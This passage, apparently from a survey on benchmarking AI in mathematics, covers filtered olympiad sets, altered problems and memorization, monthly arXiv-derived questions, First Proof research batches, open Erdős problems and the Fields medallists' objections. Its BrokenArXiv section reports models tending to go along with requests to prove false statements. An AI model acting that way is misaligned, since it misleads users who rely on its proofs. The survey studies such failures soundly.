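A and B now score zero, while C, which is no better, scores 31%. C's score has halved because the filter removed nearly all the easy problems. Someone who saw only the finished test would wrongly conclude that C is far better than A and B, and would greatly overestimate how hard new olympiad problems are for all three.

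The rule for AMO-Bench was milder, since one wrong attempt in three counted as a failure. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time would still fail that test 27% of the time. At least two of four such models would fail it about 30% of the time, so some problems that leading models usually solve could have entered the set by chance. The filtering models came from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, among others. GPT-5's 52.4% is therefore probably lower than its score would have been on all the problems the experts submitted, and comparing it with models from other families may be slightly unfair.

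### New problems with full proofs

Other organisers have commissioned problems, including 100 for the second progress prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize. IMO-ProofBench, part of the IMO-Bench collection of November 2025, includes the 18 problems that IMO medallists wrote for Luong and colleagues.

IMO-ProofBench has 60 proof problems in two halves. The basic half consists mainly of reworded existing problems, up to the difficulty of an IMO Problem 2 or 5. The advanced half contains the medallists' problems, arranged as three exam papers, along with USAMO 2025 and the reworded IMO 2024. The table shows how scores have changed, using 2025 figures from Luong and colleagues and 2026 figures from *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*.

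| Model | Reported in | Basic half | Advanced half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO version | 2025 | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 95.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 96.7% | 64.8% |

The basic half is now nearly saturated, but the advanced half was still hard for GPT-5.5, which had scored 98.2% on USAMO 2026. Different teams reported these two results, and stricter marking could explain part of the gap. Memorization probably doesn't explain it, because the advanced problems had been public for about six months and any exposure to them should have raised the model's score. The medallists' papers may be harder than that year's USAMO. If so, newly written problems can remain useful after a real contest no longer distinguishes the top models.

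### Altering 400 known problems

IMO-AnswerBench, the largest set of problems in IMO-Bench, consists of 400 altered problems from past olympiads. Luong and colleagues chose 100 each in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Experts or language models then reworded the problems, renamed their objects, changed their numbers or added irrelevant details. The team also changed yes-or-no questions so that a model could not score by guessing.

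An algebra problem from Austria's 2017 olympiad shows how this works.

| | Condition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | x, y and z are positive, and 16xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)² | What is the largest possible x + y + z? |
| Altered | a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, and a²b² = 2(a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b) | What is the largest possible a + b + c? |

The two look unrelated, but a substitution connects them. Let x stand for a + b − c, y for b + c − a, and z for a + c − b. This turns the second condition into 32xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)² and the sum a + b + c into x + y + z, written s below. Since (x + y)(x + z) = xs + yz, which is at least 2√(xyzs), the right-hand side of either condition is at least 4xyzs. Therefore s is at most 4 in the original and at most 8 in the altered version, and both values are possible. A model that had learned the solution to the Austrian problem would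 need only to find the substitution, but one that recognised the problem and recalled the answer 4 would be wrong.

Some of the other alterations give less protection against memorization. In a problem from a 2005 American team selection test, students had to find a maximum in terms of n, and the answer is 2n − 1. The altered version sets n to 25 and adds an irrelevant function, so a model that remembers the formula can still get 49 by substitution. In a 2024 geometry problem, students had to prove that an angle was 45°. The altered version renames the points and makes the answer a third of the angle, so a model that remembers the original statement only has to divide 45 by 3.

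To measure the effect, Luong and colleagues ran five models on both versions, eight times per problem.

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 67.9% | 3.5 |
| o3 | 63.9% | 61.1% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8% | 23.0% | 1.8 |

The drops are consistent but small, except in number theory, where Grok 4 and o3 did slightly better on the altered versions. Luong and colleagues mention a gap of up to 11.2% for o4-mini, but in their results the gap for that model is at most 6.3 points in any subject.

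A small drop in score may mean that memory contributed little to the original scores, or that the alterations left much of what the models had memorized usable. The examples above make the second explanation hard to rule out. Part of the drop may also come from added difficulty, since a model has to undo an extra substitution or ignore an irrelevant function.

In the first published results on IMO-AnswerBench, the version of Gemini Deep Think that had entered the IMO led with 80.0%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 60.8%. By May 2026, Nemotron-Cascade-2, an open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters, had reached 80.5%. *Ask-E* (2026), a paper on training models to write questions, reports an average of about 44% for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. That is close to the 45.8% that Moonshot's far larger Kimi-K2 had scored a year earlier. Since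 small models do this well, we can probably learn little about the leading ones from IMO-AnswerBench.

High scores on it are also weak evidence that a model can write proofs, because altering a problem stops a model from reciting the old answer but not from guessing the new one. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another small open-weight model, got 78.0% of the short answers right but earned only 7.1% of the marks on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench.

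### How far scores fall

Researchers had tried altered problems well before models reached olympiad level. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes testing a 62-billion-parameter model on modified versions of twenty MATH problems it had solved in their original form. The model did not clearly do better on the originals. Later experiments with more problems did find drops in accuracy, and their size depended heavily on the kind of change.

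*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains two altered versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. Twelve doctoral students wrote them, keeping the wording as close to the original as possible but changing the answer. The original method still solves the simple version, but the hard version needs a different method. The table shows the results for four of the 18 models tested.

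| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Simple changes hardly affected the two strongest models in the table, but the results for the small MetaMath-13B show memorisation unusually clearly. MATH has separate problems for training and testing models. On the training problems, simple changes cut MetaMath's score from 32.3% to 7.3%, while on the test problems its score went from 5.2% to 7.8%. If the changes had made the problems harder, the test score should have fallen too.

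The hard changes are more difficult to interpret because they were meant to make the problems harder, so even a model that had never seen the originals would probably lose marks. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% of them to memorisation, compared with 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In one of their examples, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation. The original asks for the probability that the three sit next to one another, which is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a particular order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Only two of the six possible orders put the middle person second, so the answer is 1/12 × 2/6 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 trials. In 30% of those failures, it treated the new condition as the original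 one.

*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 Putnam problems and uses programs to produce endless variations of 100 of them. The programs change numbers as well as names in 37 problems. In the other 63, they change only names and wording, so the answers stay the same. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest on the originals, with 41.9% on the full set. Its score fell by 19.6 points on the variations according to the paper's abstract, or by 17% according to its results section. The other 18 models also did worse on the variations.

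Gulati and colleagues then contaminated a model on purpose by training it until it had learned the original problems.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 23% | 80% |
| Variations | 12% | 33% |

The gap between scores on the original and altered problems grew from 11 points to 47, so a large gap is a useful warning of contamination. But the score on the altered problems also nearly tripled, so altering them removed most, but far from all, of the benefit of having seen the originals.

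One of the variations shows why some of the benefit remains. The original problem asks how many points in a grid with coordinates from 0 to 2011 cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral, and the answer is 10,053. Changing 2011 to 4680 changes the answer to 23,398. Both answers equal 5N − 2, where N is the largest coordinate, so a model that has learned the solution can answer every variation.

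### Newer models and harder changes

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, separated cosmetic changes to problems from deeper ones. They made five new versions of each of the 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. Four versions only renamed the variables, sometimes misleadingly, for example by calling a volume "surfacearea". The fifth changed the setting and the answer but kept the overall plan of the proof.

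Across 18 models, the median drop was about 2 points for the most damaging kind of renaming and about 10 points for a changed setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.4% to 63.5% when the setting changed, and o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6%. Even the top five models lost 10 to 12 points more from a changed setting than from the average renaming. Hao and colleagues also found a large gap on a newer model.

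Their findings on cosmetic changes agree with those of *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which uses fixed rules to change the text of AIME problems without changing their difficulty. Hao and colleagues report that its 13 kinds of change had little effect on leading models.

Deeper changes can still make a model fail more often on particular problems. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) edits problems from the public reference set of the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize. Some edits keep the answer the same but exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions, and others leave the problem with no solution. On one problem, edits of the first kind cut the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 70% to 20%. The organisers presented this drop as an example, so it is not an estimate of the average effect.

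A lower score on problems that have been changed more deeply does not necessarily mean that a model had memorized the originals, because the new versions can be harder. In a 1938 Putnam problem about a buoy made of a cylinder and two equal cones, the best ratio of height to radius is 2√5/5. Hao and colleagues' version has one cone instead of two, and the ratio is now the solution of a cubic equation, about 1.552. The method is the same, but the algebra is much harder. *MathConstruct* tests this effect directly, with 24 variations of each of ten problems. Google's Flash Thinking model solved nearly all the smallest variations but did worse as the answers became longer, because it had more calculation to get right.

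Mistakes in the altered problems would also lower models' scores. Hao and colleagues have o3 write the new setting and five copies of o3 check it. All five must approve it twice in a row. The researchers calculate that a flawed problem has less than one chance in ten billion of passing, but this assumes that the copies make mistakes independently, and copies of the same model are likely to miss the same errors. A manual check of 10% of the accepted problems found no serious errors, which is better evidence that the problems are sound.

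### Paying for problems and keeping them secret

At AMO-Bench's rates, the roughly 135 problems needed to tell a solve rate of 0.90 from one of 0.98 would cost $20,000 to $27,000 in fees for accepted problems. The total cost would be higher because reviewers also have to read rejected problems. Altering existing problems is far cheaper, and Hao and colleagues' software produced new settings for all 1,051 Putnam problems in under three hours.

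Both kinds of problem stop being fresh once they are published. Meituan released AMO-Bench with its experts' solutions, and Google released IMO-Bench in full. Luong and colleagues expect developers' software to collect the problems and solutions for future training sets, and call preventing this a challenge for the whole field. Gulati and colleagues raised a model's score by 57 points by training it on the original problems, which shows how much a developer could gain by training on a published test.

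A private set avoids this, but fewer people can find its mistakes. If Meituan had kept AMO-Bench secret, the faulty Problem 35 might still be lowering models' scores by two points, and the copied contest problem might still count as original. Outsiders would also have to trust the owner's scores, as with any private test.

Gulati and colleagues propose releasing the programs that generate variations, so that testers can produce new ones as needed. But a developer can use the same programs to generate thousands of practice problems, and a model trained on those would soon learn the rule 5N − 2 for the spirals.

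Owners could instead keep a set private while it is in use and publish it afterwards, as contests do with their papers. Outsiders could then check the problems and the marking, but only after people had relied on the scores. Owners would also have to pay for a new set each time. At Meituan's rates, the fees for 50 problems would be $7,500 to $10,000.

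## Problems taken from current research

Mathematicians post thousands of new papers every month, most of which prove something new. Evaluators began taking problems from this research as the leading models approached full marks on contests. Research problems also go beyond school mathematics and need not be solvable by a student in an afternoon. Evaluators can write questions about a new paper before the next models train on it, or ask mathematicians for unpublished results.

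### Monthly questions from new papers

MathArena's ArXivMath takes its questions from arXiv, a website where mathematicians post papers, usually before a journal publishes them. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes how the team makes a new set each month from the previous month's papers:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the abstracts. If an abstract states a result with a single answer that a program can check, Gemini writes a question about it. This produces about 200 questions.
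2. Gemini discards questions that make no sense without the paper. It reads the full text to add conditions missing from the abstract, and drops a question if earlier work cited in the paper gives the answer away. It also drops papers that mention using AI, and searches the web to check that the authors have published in the field before.
3. A member of the team reviews the remaining questions and removes any doubtful ones, which leaves about 30. People check again after the models have answered, because an answer sometimes reveals an ambiguity.

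One question, reproduced by the testing software EvalScope, concerns an expression like a polynomial of degree d, except that its coefficients may vary periodically. It asks for the sum of the indices of the constant coefficients. The answer, r(2d − r − 1)/2, is the sum of the whole numbers from d − r to d − 1, so the paper's theorem was probably that the r coefficients just below the leading one are constant. A model that finds this pattern in a few examples gets full credit without proving anything, as on the AIME.

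ArXivMath largely solves the shortage of fresh problems. It provides 30 questions a month, so collecting the roughly 135 needed to separate two strong models takes less than five months instead of more than eleven years. Marking also takes little work because a program does most of it. But the filter against AI use will remove more and more papers as mathematicians adopt AI tools.

The questions are also becoming easy for the best models. GPT-5.5 led with 74.1% on the 103 questions from January to April 2026. On the 49 questions of the June set, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them, according to LLM Reference, a website that collects test results. With MathArena's usual four attempts per question, these scores would be 178 and 179 right answers out of 196, a difference of one answer. The June questions may have been easier than the earlier ones, but a score of 91%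 leaves little room to measure further progress.

### Proofs that nobody has published

First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, tests whether AI systems can prove results that mathematicians have proved but not published. In February 2026 the organisers posted ten problems online and gave everyone a week to solve them. AI systems solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, but some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was hard to tell how much people had helped. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that, for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts to present.

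The organisers therefore ran the second batch themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), contributors supplied problems with proofs of at most eight pages and promised not to discuss them with AI systems that might keep the text. They also wrote down in advance how new and difficult they thought each proof was. An expert then checked the proof.

Before the test, contributors tried the problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit. None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. The organisers discarded only two problems at this stage, both because the result followed quickly from published work, so model failure seems to have played little part in the selection.

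Four systems then had 24 hours to solve all ten problems without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and check their work. Thirty experts marked the proofs without knowing which system had written them, with at least two experts reading each proof. They rated each proof essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or unacceptable. The first two ratings counted as a pass, so a correct proof could not fail because of missing citations or poor writing.

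The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro. It solved six or seven problems, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone solved four or five (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). The counts are uncertain because some proofs were on the border between needing minor and major revisions. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for one problem because of a technical fault.

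Even deciding what counts as a solution can be difficult. In Problem 3, non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is included independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights are, the included ones add up to at least p with probability at least p. For p between 1/3 and 1/2, three equal weights are a counterexample, because at least two must be included to reach p, and the probability of that is 3p² − 2p³, which is less than p. For p between 1/2 and 1, two equal weights are a counterexample, because both must be included and p² is less than p.

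Unlike an IMO problem, this one had no known complete solution. The contributors suspected that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3 but could prove it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil found the counterexamples and proved the inequality for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. Its answer was also incomplete, but in a different way from the contributors', and all three referees recommended only minor revisions.

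The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Larry Guth had spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on Problem 4, and no system made substantial progress on it. Richard Schwartz had worked off and on for about four years on a question about paper Möbius bands, and three systems solved Problem 2, a variation on that question, by adapting his published proof.

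Some of those solutions reused Schwartz's labels for points without citing him for the argument. The solution to Problem 2 was unpublished, but a similar solution was already in print, much as researchers had found near copies of AIME questions. Other solutions relied less on existing work. One system's solution to Problem 5, on random processes, differed from the contributors' proof and impressed the referees.

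### The third batch

In October 2026 the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. They now scored correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that an average of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. A blank answer scored zero but a wrong proof could score below zero, so the scoring discouraged doubtful proofs.

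The table combines the pass counts with the base models listed in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

| System | Main base model | Problems passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | none besides itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 left blank |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and GPT-6 Astra $36. In the June batch, they had cost about $3,200 and $117, and each had solved two fewer problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches, despite the apparent rapid progress, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

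Unlike ArXivMath, First Proof requires rigour, but its samples are small, like those of the olympiads. By the calculation used earlier for a perfect IMO paper, nine passes out of ten are compatible with a solve rate as low as 0.61, the same figure as for six out of six. Each batch also requires thirty experts, and the organisers must collect new problems for the next one. Those problems may also need to be harder, because one system has already solved nine.

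### Private sets

Epoch AI's FrontierMath and RiemannBench, both research-level tests, keep their questions private instead of replacing them. Testers can give every new model the same questions, which makes it easier to compare models released a year apart. The questions can also draw on mathematics well beyond the olympiads without appearing in public training data.

Sets of research questions have the same disadvantages as private olympiad sets, and undetected mistakes matter more as questions get harder. MathArena had a list of 24 problems for Apex before it found that half were faulty. Every model can fail a question because the answer key is wrong, so a set that keeps the questions no model solves also tends to keep errors. The errors in Apex were easier to find than they would be in a private set of research questions, because Apex used public problems with published solutions.

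### How well olympiad scores predict research scores

MathArena has tested the same models on contests and on research questions. The table includes its results on BrokenArXiv, which measures whether models claim to prove false statements. Gemini creates each problem by changing a true statement from a new abstract into a plausible one that contradicts it. MathArena then asks the tested model to prove the false version, and gives it full credit if it points out the error or admits that it has no proof.

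| Model | USAMO 2026 | Final-answer contests | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 92.3% | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 82.3% | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.8% | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7% | 76.1% | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 78.3% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 66.1% | 45.0% | 9.2% |

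Models rank in almost the same order on the USAMO and ArXivMath, with only Kimi and Claude changing places. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.89. Some of that correlation must reflect general progress, since a better model tends to do better on both kinds of test.

The USAMO is much less reliable for predicting the gap between two particular models. GPT-5.4 beat Gemini by 21 points on the USAMO but by less than one point on ArXivMath. Claude and Step 3.5 Flash were only 2.4 points apart on the USAMO, yet Claude led by 13 on ArXivMath.

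The form of the answer probably explains much of this. Gemini and Claude both did better on final-answer contests than their USAMO scores suggest, and ArXivMath also grades only final answers. ArXivMath scores have a correlation of 0.97 with scores on the final-answer contests, higher than their correlation with USAMO scores. Seven models are too few for that difference to be strong evidence, but it suggests that these gaps depend more on a model's ability to write rigorous proofs than on whether the questions come from school contests or research. Gemini also wrote the ArXivMath questions, which may have helped it.

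BrokenArXiv contains requests to prove false statements, which contests never include, so it can reveal a difference that the olympiad could not. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were three points apart on the USAMO and 34 apart on BrokenArXiv. The low scores come partly from models' tendency to go along with the request. When Gemini instead had to decide whether each statement was true or false, it rejected 61% of the false ones.

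Kimi K3 had scored 35 on IMO 2026 in one outside test and 42 in another, both enough for gold. But Humanize, which used Kimi K3, solved none of First Proof's ten research problems in October, at a cost of about $2,000. The reviewers judged Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the same problems, a difference too large to attribute to luck.

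The comparison is not entirely fair to Kimi K3. *Continual Graph Memory* notes that GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean had web search, while the other two systems ran without it. Results also depend on the harness, since three systems using GPT-6 Astra solved four, seven and nine problems. Still, a model can clearly earn a gold-medal score on the IMO and fail completely on research proofs.

### Open problems and the Fields medallists' declaration

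Open problems are the freshest test problems, because there is normally no solution to memorise. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. Unlike the original FrontierMath, the test does not rely on secret answers. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

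Using Lean removes the need for expert markers, but the test is currently too hard to rank most models. A model that solves none of the 68 problems could still have a true solve rate of up to about 4%, so even GPT-6 Astra's lead could be luck. A model may also find a proof but fail to write it in Lean. GPT-5.5 scored only 17% on ArXivLean, MathArena's set of recent research results to be proved in Lean.

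Adamczewski and Bloom wanted a controlled test because announcements of solved problems are poor evidence of what a model can usually do. They cite a lecture by Terence Tao, who pointed out that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and how much humans helped. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

Other mathematicians object to the practice itself. On 11 September 2026, Tao (2026) announced *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration came about a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems.

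Twenty-five Fields medallists have warned that using important open problems as a benchmark for AI may harm mathematics, according to a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve such problems, but they see solving problems as a means to understanding and only a rough measure of it. In their view, a famous problem matters largely because people usually have to develop new ideas to solve it, and companies that rush to announce answers leave too little time to explain those ideas or credit earlier work. The medallists also worry about students, who learn to do research by working on problems themselves.

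More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that understanding is the true value of mathematics but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb, and groups of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs as they do these. Nguyen's argument is a reasonable answer to the worry about understanding, but not to the questions of how students would learn or who would get credit. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, did not sign and explained why on his blog.

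First Proof partly avoids the objection because people have already solved its problems, so an AI solution does not take a famous question away from them. But it too tests only proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues think that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it.

Companies still used open problems to show what their models could do after the declaration. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that on 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted. Publishing the number of attempts addressed one of Tao's complaints, but the company released the prompts for only ten of the results. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean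 proof, although nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within days, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs.
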